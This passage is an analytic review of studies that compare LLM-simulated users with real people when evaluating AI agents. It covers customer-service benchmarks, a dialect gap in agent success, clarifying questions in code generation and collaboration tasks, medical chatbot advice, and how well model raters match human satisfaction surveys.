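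Seshadri and colleagues compared every group of participants with the same simulated results, so each level gap in this table is 50.0 minus the group's success rate.

| Group | Task success | Level gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2% | −2.2 | 11.3 |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | −2.1 | 14.5 |
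| African American Vernacular English, all | 39.4% | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| Aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 10.1 | 21.6 |
| Aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 | 17.6 |

The small gap for the United States as a whole is an average of two groups with very different results. The simulated success rate was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error for Standard American English speakers was 11.7, not far above the 8.6 or so that a perfect simulator might have had. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the groups, because the tasks and the simulated results were the same for both.

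After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English still had about 1.8 times the odds of success that speakers of African American Vernacular English had. The difference in success rates widened with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to almost 19 among the oldest, though only 22 people in the oldest group spoke African American Vernacular English.

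Much of the difference came from the agent taking the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item or payment method. This happened in 39.0 percent of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2 percent of those with speakers of Standard American English. A well-placed question can sometimes catch such a mistake, so an agent that asks good questions might narrow the difference.

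The cause of the difference is less clear. By design, all the speakers of one dialect were Black and all the speakers of the other were White. Everyone worked from instructions in standard English, and the study didn't measure how much of each dialect appeared in the messages. The agent may have misunderstood dialect, or the groups may have differed in some way that the adjustment missed.

The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Participants in India came within 4 points of the simulated score, but their calibration error was as high as that of young speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the overall rate is again not enough on its own.

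### How close the best simulators come

People also differ from one another, so even a perfect simulator would not match every group of them. To estimate how much they differ, Zhou and colleagues applied the calibration error to their three batches of participants, with tasks in five difficulty groups, and got 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points. Among the simulators in the paper's main results, GPT-4o had the lowest error, at 0.096. On this measure, replacing people with GPT-4o changed the agent's results by only 1.5 points more than replacing them with other people.

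A few simulators in the full list of 31 have even lower errors, such as Qwen3-Next-80B at 0.087 and Gemini-2.5-Flash at 0.086. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an error of 0.081, the same as the human batches. Its margin is also identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

Chance probably accounts for most of the 8.1 points. If the tasks divide evenly among the five difficulty groups, each batch has 33 conversations per group, and two batches of equally able people would typically differ by about 8 points by chance. The agent's success with the best simulators was therefore close to its success with people, even though simulators and people write very differently. This doesn't prove that the best simulators are as good as people, because an error of a few points would be hard to detect in a study of this size.

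The 14-point inflation in the study's headline result comes from a simulator other than GPT-4o. A level gap can't be larger than the calibration error, so GPT-4o's gap is at most 9.6 points in either direction, while the simulator that produced the 77.8 percent must have a calibration error of at least 14.2 points. The median error for the 27 role-playing simulators is 12.3 points, which is 4 points above the figure for people. "Up to 77.8 percent" therefore describes a badly chosen simulator more than a typical one.

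An agent can also do much worse with a simulated user than with people. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest GPT model in the study, had an error of 0.339 as a simulator. No simulator gave a success rate more than 14.2 points above the human one, so inflated success can't account for all of that error. On some groups of tasks, the agent must have done considerably worse with GPT-3.5-turbo than with people. The error dropped to 0.105 when the researchers replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent, although they had to reuse the human results from GPT-5.2. A simulator's accuracy may therefore depend on which agent is being tested.

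Zhou and colleagues argue that the scores are inflated because simulated users give all the relevant information at once, cooperate through the agent's mistakes and never get frustrated, which puts the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but the comparison between simulators gives it little support. GPT-4o has one of the lowest scores for human-like communication but also one of the lower calibration errors. GPT-5.1 comes closest to people in how it reacts when things go wrong, yet it has one of the six highest calibration errors. The behavioural measures don't capture how completely a simulator carries out its instructions, which might matter more than its tone.

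### The four fine-tuned simulators

The study included four simulators fine-tuned on human conversation, which should help if simulators make the agent's job too easy by not behaving like people. The agent's success rate did fall with all four (UserLM-8B, CoSER-8B, HumanLike-7B and HumanLM-opinion), but it fell below its rate with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions, not to their being realistically difficult customers. They point to the models' low scores on an overall index that combines behaviour, ratings and calibration.

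The index is weak evidence for this, since it doesn't measure whether a simulator follows instructions. It also doesn't separate the fine-tuned models from the rest. CoSER-8B scores 67.2 out of 100 on the index, higher than 13 of the 27 role-playing simulators. CoSER-8B's calibration error of 0.109 is lower than that of 18 of them, so the agent's results with CoSER-8B were fairly close to its results with people.

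Comparing HumanLike-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers don't do, gives better evidence for the explanation. Judging by its full name, HumanLike-7B was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, which is also one of the role-playing simulators. The original model has a calibration error of 0.125, and the fine-tuned version 0.220. The fine-tuned version's communication style is hardly any closer to people's (35.7 out of 100, up from 35.2), and its clarification behaviour is much further away (51.6, down from 75.4). The training apparently made the model worse at playing a customer without making it noticeably more humanlike.

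UserLM-8B also fits the explanation, because it sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. CoSER-8B is the doubtful case, because it may have failed some tasks by role-playing poorly and others by behaving like a difficult customer. Only reading the failed conversations could show how many tasks failed for each reason.

### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues did this kind of reading by hand for GPT-4o, using two samples of 45 failed conversations matched for task difficulty. The samples show how much the agent and the user each contributed to the failures.

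| Failed conversations with | User at fault | Agent at fault | Both at fault | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 40.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 62.2% | 24.5% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

The agent was the most common cause of failure in conversations with simulated users, while the user was the most common cause in conversations with people. The samples are small, and both differences are only slightly larger than their margins of error of about 20 points. The results also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who would have had trouble ignoring which conversations were simulated because the simulated users were much more polite.

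These are shares of the failed conversations, not of all conversations. About half of the simulated conversations and slightly more than half of the human ones failed, so the agent caused a failure in very roughly 24 percent of all simulated conversations and 13 percent of all human ones. The agent was not necessarily more careful with people, since a user's early mistake can ruin a conversation before the agent makes one of its own.

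The kinds of error also differ. The agent took an unnecessary action in 5.6 percent of simulated conversations and in 7.6 to 13.3 percent of human ones, depending on the group. But it omitted or misstated information the user should have received in 31.4 percent of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2 to 23.6 percent of human ones. A team that used simulated conversations to decide what to fix would spend more time on the agent's replies and less on the misunderstandings that precede an unwanted change to an order.

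Some of the failures the researchers blamed on people arise from the role-playing. In one of the 18 tasks, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one and, if there are several, to take the most expensive because they believe "price is quality". If a participant forgets this line and picks a cheaper board, the automatic check records a failure even though they got the board they asked for. A real customer who made the same choice would have had no such instruction to violate. The human success rate in both studies may therefore underestimate how often real customers get what they want, which would make simulators seem to overestimate success by more than they do.

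Other user mistakes are real, and a clarification-seeking agent is supposed to catch some of them. If a customer gives the wrong order number, the agent can notice that the order doesn't contain the item they described and ask about it. In the study, such a failure is classified as the user's error, although a better question from the agent might have prevented it.

### A test outside customer service

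Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in their randomised study of health advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios in which the reader has symptoms at home and must decide what to do. Each participant named the conditions that might be relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

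The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, running each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots.

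| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user, after talking to a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person, after talking to a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Real users' success rates were at least 26 percentage points lower than simulated users' for naming a condition and at least 13 points lower for choosing a course of action. Success here depends on the user's own final answer, whereas in τ-bench it depends on what the agent did, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies. People left out symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations with them. Even when the chatbots did mention one, people often failed to include it in their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions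 per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

The simulation would also have misled anyone deciding whether to offer such a chatbot. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had, which implies that the control group named one a little less than half the time. Simulated users did so 60.7 percent of the time, so the chatbots would have seemed to help when people did better without them. The researchers did not simulate a control group, so this isn't strictly a reversal. People chose a course of action about equally well with and without a chatbot.

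The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, simulated users chose the right course of action either every time or never, while people's answers varied. Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting human success from simulated success across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose together point for point. The slope for the course of action was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot, and the slope for naming a condition was close to zero or slightly negative. These slopes are imprecise because they rest on only ten scenarios, but all six intervals exclude 1.

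The study is a less direct test of clarification-seeking. The chatbots could ask questions, but the researchers do not report how often they did. In a random sample of 30 human conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. In the other nine, the missing symptoms never came up. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and that chatbots giving medical advice will need to question their users too.

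The conversations date from the autumn of 2024, and newer models ask questions more readily. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models each responded to four scripted patients. In 8 of the 12 cases, the model's first reply included at least three questions about how urgent the problem was. But in 9 of the 12, the model also gave advice on managing the problem at home before the patient had answered anything. With an added instruction, the models asked the urgency questions in all 12 first replies and never gave home-management advice first. Because the patients' messages were scripted, the test can't show whether a worried person would read past the advice and answer the questions.

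## Whether asking still beats not asking

The τ-bench studies tested only one agent each with people, so they can't show whether an agent that asks does better than one that acts on its best guess. PeopleJoin can't either, because Jhamtani and colleagues tested an agent that contacted nobody, but only in simulation. A few other studies tested an asking and a non-asking version with both simulated and real users. In all of them, people did better with the version that asked, or preferred its results. It is harder to establish how much of that advantage came from the questions.

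### Three tasks and three agents

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these comparisons. A user and an agent work in a shared online workspace on one of three tasks. In travel planning, they write an itinerary using searches for flights, hotels and restaurants. In related work, they write a research paper's discussion of earlier research. In tabular analysis, they run code on tables of data to answer a research question. Both can edit the shared document, and either can act or send a message without waiting for the other.

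The researchers tested three versions of the agent. The autonomous agent receives the request and works alone. The plain collaborative agent can also message the user or wait. The situational-planning agent has the same actions, but before it writes anything, it decides whether to message the user, work on the task or do nothing.

The study compares an agent that can communicate with one that can't, and asking questions is only part of that difference. The agent can also send progress reports or request approval, and users can volunteer information it never asked for.

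In the simulated condition, GPT-4o played the user and had information that the agent could not see. This was a budget limit or similar requirement for a trip, three to nine hints about headings, citations and style for a related-work section, and background knowledge about the data for an analysis. The simulated user could answer questions, volunteer feedback, do some of the work, wait or end the session. Automatic graders scored the results from 0 to 1. The travel grader checked the plan against common sense and the user's constraints, GPT-4 marked the related-work sections against a rubric, and the analysis grader checked whether the agent's finding matched a reference finding.

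### Scores with simulated users

All the agents in this table ran on GPT-4o, so the scores themselves are out of date. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Agent | Sessions that produced a result | Average score of those results | Average score if no result counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Autonomous | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.516 |
| Travel planning | Plain collaborative | 74.5% | 0.641 | 0.478 |
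| Travel planning | Situational planning | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.490 |
| Related work | Autonomous | 96.0% | 0.583 | 0.560 |
| Related work | Plain collaborative | 98.0% | 0.588 | 0.576 |
| Related work | Situational planning | 97.0% | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| Tabular analysis | Autonomous | 99.1% | 0.408 | 0.404 |
| Tabular analysis | Plain collaborative | 92.7% | 0.311 | 0.288 |
| Tabular analysis | Situational planning | 89.1% | 0.434 | 0.387 |

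Being allowed to communicate improved the plain agent's results in travel planning, barely changed them in related work and worsened them in tabular analysis. The situational-planning agent produced better results than the autonomous one in all three tasks. Shao and colleagues also ran the agents on GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and across the four models the situational-planning agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

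However, the published score leaves out sessions that ended with an empty document, and the collaborative agents had more of these in travel planning and tabular analysis. If an empty document counts as 0, the situational-planning agent keeps its lead only in related work. In tabular analysis, it then scores lower than the autonomous agent with all four models, by between a fraction of a point and 6 points out of 100.

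The researchers attribute the missing results to poor coordination within a limit of 30 steps. But on GPT-4o, the situational-planning agent never used up its 30 actions in travel planning or tabular analysis, so those sessions must have ended for another reason. The simulated user may have ended them, since it can end a session at any time. Missing results were the collaborative agents' biggest weakness in simulation, but none of the sessions with real users ended without a result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants making sure that the work got finished.

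### Preferences of 99 people

The human condition had 99 participants and 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Everyone worked with the situational-planning agent on GPT-4o. The researchers used personal contacts, the freelancing site Upwork and the research platform Prolific to look for people who needed the work done or had relevant expertise. These participants had more of a stake in the result than the role-players in the τ-bench studies. At the end, each participant compared the joint result with what the autonomous agent had produced from their original request.

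| | Travel planning | Related work | Tabular analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| 95 percent interval | 76–96% | 53–79% | 62–86% |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Share of user's actions spent working directly on the task | 24% | 32% | 21% |

All three intervals exclude 50 percent. The related-work result is the least certain, because its interval starts just above 50 percent and is probably too narrow, since some people took part more than once.

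It's less clear that the agent's questions caused these wins. Participants did part of the work themselves, and an itinerary a user has corrected should beat an unedited first draft even if the agent never asks anything. A fairer test would also let users correct the autonomous agent's draft. Participants also knew which result they had worked on.

Answering questions may also make people less critical. In *Is That Clear?*, 90 people answered two clarifying questions before an assistant recommended, for example, an apartment or a pair of earbuds, and another 90 received the recommendation immediately. Each participant went through three scenarios, and in two of them the recommendation broke a requirement they had in writing. Those who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept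 a fault if a question had covered that part of the decision. A similar effect in Collaborative Gym would inflate the win rates, although it probably couldn't produce an 86 percent preference by itself.

Shao and colleagues also applied the automatic rubric to the related-work sections from the human sessions. These scored 0.660, nearly the same as the 0.658 in simulation, though the papers were different. They report no rubric score for the autonomous agent on the participants' papers, so the effect of asking on this score can't be compared between simulated and real users.

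Satisfaction did not simply follow the win rates. People were most satisfied with tabular analysis, where the agent wrote and ran most of the code while they thought of further questions. They were close to neutral about related work, because many had firm views on how to organise the literature and had to direct the agent step by step. Satisfaction also depended on the interface. In a follow-up on travel planning and tabular analysis, 20 professionals per task used a version in which user and agent had to take turns, then the normal version. Average satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 in travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 in tabular analysis, though practice may explain some of the rise because everyone used the normal version second.

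### Why tabular analysis is not a reversal

In simulated tabular analysis, the plain collaborative agent scored 0.311, the autonomous agent 0.408, and the collaborative agent with situational planning 0.434. The human test used the situational-planning agent, and people preferred its results to the autonomous agent's 74 percent of the time, which is consistent with the simulation.

That simulated lead of 0.026 is only two or three tasks out of about 100, because the tabular grader marks each answer right or wrong. The paper marks the lead as statistically significant, which is surprising for so few tasks, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of delivered results. If missing results count as 0, the lead becomes a deficit of about 0.018, with a margin of error of roughly 0.13 if we treat the two sets of sessions as independent. The simulation therefore doesn't show which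 agent is better at tabular analysis, but the human participants had a clear preference.

The simulated and human tests also used different judges. The automatic grader checks for one particular finding, whereas someone analysing data may prefer a report because it is easier to read or answers a question they thought of halfway through. Asking could therefore lose in simulation and win with real users without either result being wrong.

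A developer who had tested only the plain agent in simulation would still have wrongly concluded that communication harms data analysis. That agent seems to have made poor use of its freedom to communicate. Shao and colleagues measured how evenly the user and agent shared the initiative, on a scale from 0 (one took all of it) to 1 (they shared it equally). In simulated tabular analysis, sessions averaged 0.10 with the plain agent and 0.40 with the situational-planning agent. With real users, the situational-planning agent's sessions averaged 0.74.

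### Failures to ask and failures to remember

The researchers sorted the failures in 150 human sessions and 150 simulated ones into 26 types. Communication failures, such as not reporting progress, occurred in 65 percent of the human sessions and 80 percent of the simulated ones. Failures of situational awareness, such as ignoring what the user had said earlier, occurred in 40 percent of the human sessions and 47 percent of the simulated ones. The types common in human sessions were mostly common in simulated ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

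The similarity is weaker for the failures that matter most to a clarification-seeking agent.

| Failure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Did not ask when the user's input was ambiguous or insufficient | 11% | 5% |
| Took a critical action without confirmation | 18% | 8% |
| Repeated a question after ignoring earlier messages | 13% | 26% |

The agent failed to ask for clarification more often with real users and repeated questions more often with simulated ones. The difference in missed clarifications is barely within the range expected by chance, but it fits the τ-bench finding that people write shorter messages. A developer who looked only at the simulated sessions would probably work on the agent's memory before its ability to notice ambiguity.

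Checking whether the simulated user seemed human would not have revealed these differences to outside judges. Annotators who compared a simulated session with a human one called the pair indistinguishable 26 percent of the time. When they did try to tell the two apart, they were right 56.9 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

### ClarifyGPT's ambiguous programming requests

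In code generation, the asking and non-asking versions can face exactly the same automatic check. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, had GPT-4 write short Python functions from one-sentence descriptions. Their example of an ambiguous description is a request to sort a list that doesn't mention whether the order should be ascending or descending. ClarifyGPT handles such a request in four steps:

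1. A language model writes some test inputs for the function, and a program makes many more by altering them slightly.
2. The language model writes several versions of the function. If they all give the same outputs on the test inputs, ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear and returns one of them.
3. If the outputs differ, it groups the versions by their outputs and shows the language model one from each group. The language model works out what the versions disagree about and writes questions to settle it.
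4. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and answers to the original request, and the language model writes the final function.

ClarifyGPT classified 140 of the 427 problems in MBPP-sanitized as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, with three people answering for each problem. In the simulated condition, a language model answered instead. The final function had to pass all of a problem's tests. MBPP-ET has the same problems but about 100 tests for each, compared with about three in MBPP-sanitized.

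| Problems passed by GPT-4 | MBPP-sanitized | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 70.96% | 51.52% |
| Questions, simulated answers | 78.69% | 58.47% |
| Questions, human answers | 80.80% | 60.19% |
| Effect gap | −2.1 points | −1.7 points |

The simulation slightly underestimated the benefit of asking, by about nine problems on MBPP-sanitized. If the whole gain came from the 140 problems with questions, asking raised success on them by about 30 percentage points with human answers and 24 with simulated ones.

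The human participants in Mu and colleagues' study, like the simulator, worked out their answers from test cases that gave the expected outputs. They didn't have to decide what they wanted or remember anything. The close match shows that a language model could read test cases about as well as experienced programmers. Mu and colleagues take it as proof that the simulator is a good proxy for people, but it doesn't show how people would answer about a function they actually needed, with no tests to consult.

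The comparison with the non-asking version has a similar problem, because GPT-4 without questions got no information from the test cases. Removing the worked examples from ClarifyGPT's prompts also cut the gain with simulated answers on MBPP-sanitized from 7.7 points to 1.2, and the researchers didn't try that version with people. Choosing when to ask seems to have helped too. GPT-Engineer, which questioned the user about every request, passed 73.77 percent of the problems, almost 5 points less than ClarifyGPT with simulated answers.

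### TiCoder's two kinds of question

TiCoder also looks for disagreements between candidate programs, but it asks about a specific example instead of asking in words. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a function that checks whether a text consists of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no because they want only one underscore, TiCoder discards every program that accepts that text.

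To choose a question, TiCoder has a language model write candidate programs and tests, runs every test on every program and scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs:

score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

If one program passes and two fail, the score is 0.5. If all three pass, the score is 0, because the answer couldn't rule out any programs under this scheme. TiCoder asks about the highest-scoring test, removes the programs that conflict with the answer, and repeats.

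TiCoder has two versions. One shows the user an input and an output and asks whether the output is right for that input. The other shows only the input and asks the user for the right output, which gives TiCoder more information when its own guess is wrong.

The simulated user answered by running the hidden correct program on each test, not by querying a language model, so it never made a mistake. With GPT-3.5-turbo on MBPP, the program that TiCoder ranked first passed the hidden tests 75.1 percent of the time after one yes-or-no question and 78.2 percent after one request for an output, compared with 61.9 percent without questions. Unlike the non-asking version, TiCoder also ranks the remaining programs by how many of its generated tests they pass, so the questions may account for only part of the gain. The abstract reports an average improvement of 45.97 points within five questions, but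 averaging the published results for all seven models in the table gives about 33.5 points even for the better version.

In the human study, 15 people each did three programming tasks, one with each of TiCoder's two versions and one without questions. They had to find the correct program among five suggestions, or among the three or four left if they had answered TiCoder's questions correctly.

| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | Requests for an output |
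|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Asking produced a clear improvement in the yes-or-no version. The improvement in the version that requested an output was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. The benefit may be smaller in everyday programming, because the researchers chose tests that would eliminate at least one wrong suggestion in each task. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the study's participants as 15 professional developers, but ten of them were from academia.

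Requests for an output did better than yes-or-no questions throughout the simulation, but people did 20 points worse with them. With only 15 participants, the margin of error is about 30 points, so the reversal is possible but not established.

The participants' mistakes suggest why it might be real. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. When TiCoder showed the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0, everyone agreed that it was right. When it asked for the answer, half wrongly gave 3. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which introduced the method, describes an algorithm that never discards a correct program as long as the user's answers are correct. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

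Fakhoury and colleagues call their simulated results an upper bound because the simulated user never makes mistakes. Testing with such a user favours questions that ask for more information, since it doesn't account for how much harder they are to answer.

### Newer agents, one kind of user at a time

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) also found that asking helped in both conditions. The simulated user gave the agent a vague description of a target image. Within five rounds of questions, the agent's images scored at least twice as high as images made directly from the description on VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well an image fits a text. People preferred the asking agents' images in more than 80 percent of 550 cases.

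More recent studies tend to test agents with either simulated or real users, but not both. *Is That Clear?* has no simulated condition, while *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested an agent for web tasks with simulated users. The agent completed 42.6 percent of 162 tasks when the simulated user ran on a stronger language model than its own. It asked for help in only 4.3 percent of the tasks, so those requests could have added at most 4.3 points to the completion rate. Any further benefit must have come from other user input, such as feedback on the agent's plan. When the simulated user instead had extra information about the tasks, the agent relied on it for the final answer in 18 percent of tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI on three tasks, but its purpose was to learn how people check an agent's work.

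In these simulations, how much asking helps depends heavily on what the simulated user knows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) removes information from a task and has the simulated user return exactly the missing text when the agent asks, which is about the best answer an agent could get. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer and simulates users with different personalities. 78 percent of these users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9 percent contradicted it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so every attempt failed, while the original request succeeded without a question. Real users can be wrong too, but neither benchmark shows how often.

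Although the agents in *PersonaCUABench* include current models, their questions were often unnecessary. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of its runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other model asked in more than 5 percent. Of all 609 questions the models asked, only 24 percent concerned something the user had left out, and 53 percent concerned something the user had already said. Agents also asked more often on harder tasks, so comparing runs with and without a question would make asking look worse than it is.

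The autonomous agent in Collaborative Gym also could not revise its first attempt after a user's correction. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed easy corrections in simulation, their agent often found no advantage in asking a question over answering at once. In a separate test on household tasks, their agent satisfied about 6 points more of the user's preferences than an agent that always asked. To show when a question is worthwhile, a study with people would need to include both an agent that always asks and one that acts first and accepts corrections.

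### Asking against not asking, by study

In this table, "held" means that the approach that did better with simulated users also did better with real users. The Collaborative Gym rows compare the situational-planning agent with the autonomous one. The TiCoder figures for simulated users come from GPT-3.5-turbo on MBPP after one question.

| Effect | Simulated users | People | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
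| Shao and colleagues: communicating, travel planning | 0.667 against 0.591 | 86% preferred it | Automatic grader; participants | Held for finished plans |
| Shao and colleagues: communicating, related work | 0.658 against 0.583 | 66% preferred it | GPT-4 with a rubric; participants | Held, by a narrow margin with people |
| Shao and colleagues: communicating, tabular analysis | 0.434 against 0.408 | 74% preferred it | Automatic grader; participants | No reversal; simulation too close to call |
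| Mu and colleagues: asking when a request is ambiguous | +7.7 points | +9.8 points | Same automatic tests | Held, at a similar size |
| Fakhoury and colleagues: yes-or-no questions against none | +13.2 points | +44 points | Hidden tests; participants' choices checked against the correct program | Held, but the sizes are not comparable |
| Fakhoury and colleagues: requests for an output against yes-or-no questions | +3.1 points | −20 points | Hidden tests; participants' choices checked against the correct program | Possible reversal, too few people to confirm |
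| *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*: questions before drawing | At least twice the score | Over 80% preferred it | VQAScore; participants | Held |
| *Is That Clear?*: two questions before a recommendation | Not tested | More faulty recommendations accepted | Participants' decisions on planted faults | Harmful side effect, known only from people |

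## User satisfaction and the burden of questions

An agent can finish a task and still irritate the user, so a study of clarification should measure how users felt about the questions as well as what the questions achieved. Developers who have no people to ask usually either have a language model fill in the survey a human user would have received, or treat a pass on the automatic task check as a sign that the user would have been content.

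A model that fills in a user survey loses no time answering the agent's questions, so its answer about effort is a guess based on the text of the conversation. The automatic check in τ-bench doesn't measure effort, so an agent gets the same mark whether it asks one question or nine, as long as the database ends up in the right state.

### How people and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations

After each τ-bench conversation, Zhou and colleagues surveyed participants about the number of clarifying questions and the effort of answering them (low, medium or high). They also asked how smooth the clarification was, how efficient and human-like the agent seemed, whether it completed the task, how well it performed overall and whether participants would use it again.

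Language models and people answered the same survey about the same conversations, so any difference in their ratings comes from the rater, not the conversation. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to the average for the models they tested. In this table, the overall point difference and some of the percentages are calculated from the published figures.

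| Survey item | Options | GPT-5.1 minus people | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent felt human-like | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
| Would use the agent again | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | 18% |
| Agent completed the task | 5 | −0.15 | 4–5% |

The difference in human-likeness is very large for an item with only three options (no, partially and yes). The average human answer must have been below "partially", even if GPT-5.1 answered "yes" every time. GPT-5.1 rated the experience too high but the agent's success at its task slightly too low.

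Zhou and colleagues chart the answers to the two question items but draw no separate conclusion from them. An average would be a poor summary of the first item because the best answer is in the middle. If half the users want more questions and half want fewer, the average is "about right" even though no user thinks so. The share of users who chose each option would be more useful.

Averaged over the survey, the other models' ratings were off by 22 to 38 percent of the scale, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.1. Claude 3 Haiku's ratings were the closest to people's, although the messages it wrote as a simulated customer were the least like theirs in style. Three of the four fine-tuned simulators rated conversations less accurately than every role-playing simulator did, so training a model on how people write evidently doesn't teach it to rate agents as they do.

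The study reports a corresponding error between people of only 2.6 percent, which is hard to believe if it compares individual conversations. One step on a five-option item is a quarter of the scale, so people who had different conversations with the agent would have had to choose the same option about nine times in ten. The figure may instead compare group averages, which would make the models look worse than they are.

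Because people rated only one agent, the study can't show whether GPT-5.1 overrates every agent equally. Equal overrating seems unlikely when one agent asks far more questions than another, because a rater that underestimates the effort of answering will favour the agent that asks more. In an ordinary simulated test, the model would also be rating its own conversation, which may well have gone more smoothly than a real customer's.

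### When the user and the automatic check disagree

Of the 495 human conversations, about 315 passed the automatic check and 180 failed it. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed to be successful. They judged 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they counted at most 67 percent as full successes. People were therefore at least as likely to report success after a failed check as after a passed one.

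The check passed 63.6 percent of conversations, and participants considered about 68 percent successful. Although these overall rates were similar, the two results differed for nearly half of the individual conversations. Zhou and colleagues report an association of 0.168 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

Sometimes a conversation deserves to pass the check even though the user is rightly dissatisfied. Suppose a customer wants to change a ticket in a way the airline's policy forbids. An agent that explains this and leaves the booking alone passes the check because it followed the policy, but the customer still has the wrong ticket. The survey had a separate option for requests that failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81 percent of the conversations in that category passed the check. Zhou and colleagues criticise the check for passing conversations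 that left users dissatisfied. But an agent that broke the rules to please customers would be worse, so their criticism supports reporting both measures more than it supports changing the check.

In other cases the check or the task is flawed. A different final state may have served the customer just as well, and later audits found errors in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench.

Users can also be wrong about whether a conversation succeeded. A participant who misreads the instructions and returns the wrong item can't tell that the conversation failed, and will report a success. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for most of the failed human conversations they read. They used a different agent, but if the same was true here, participants' mistakes could explain much of the disagreement over failures. Real customers can also miss an agent's mistake, such as a refund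 to the wrong card, until their bank statement arrives.

Nobody has separated these explanations. To do so, someone would have to read the roughly 127 conversations that failed the check but satisfied the participant, and decide in each case whether the customer got what the instructions asked for.

The check is a poor substitute for a satisfaction survey. Ratings of passed and failed conversations were nearly the same on all eight items, including the number of questions and the effort of answering them. If an agent improved its pass rate by asking twice as many questions, the score would not show whether this annoyed users.

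### A helpful and an unhelpful shopping agent

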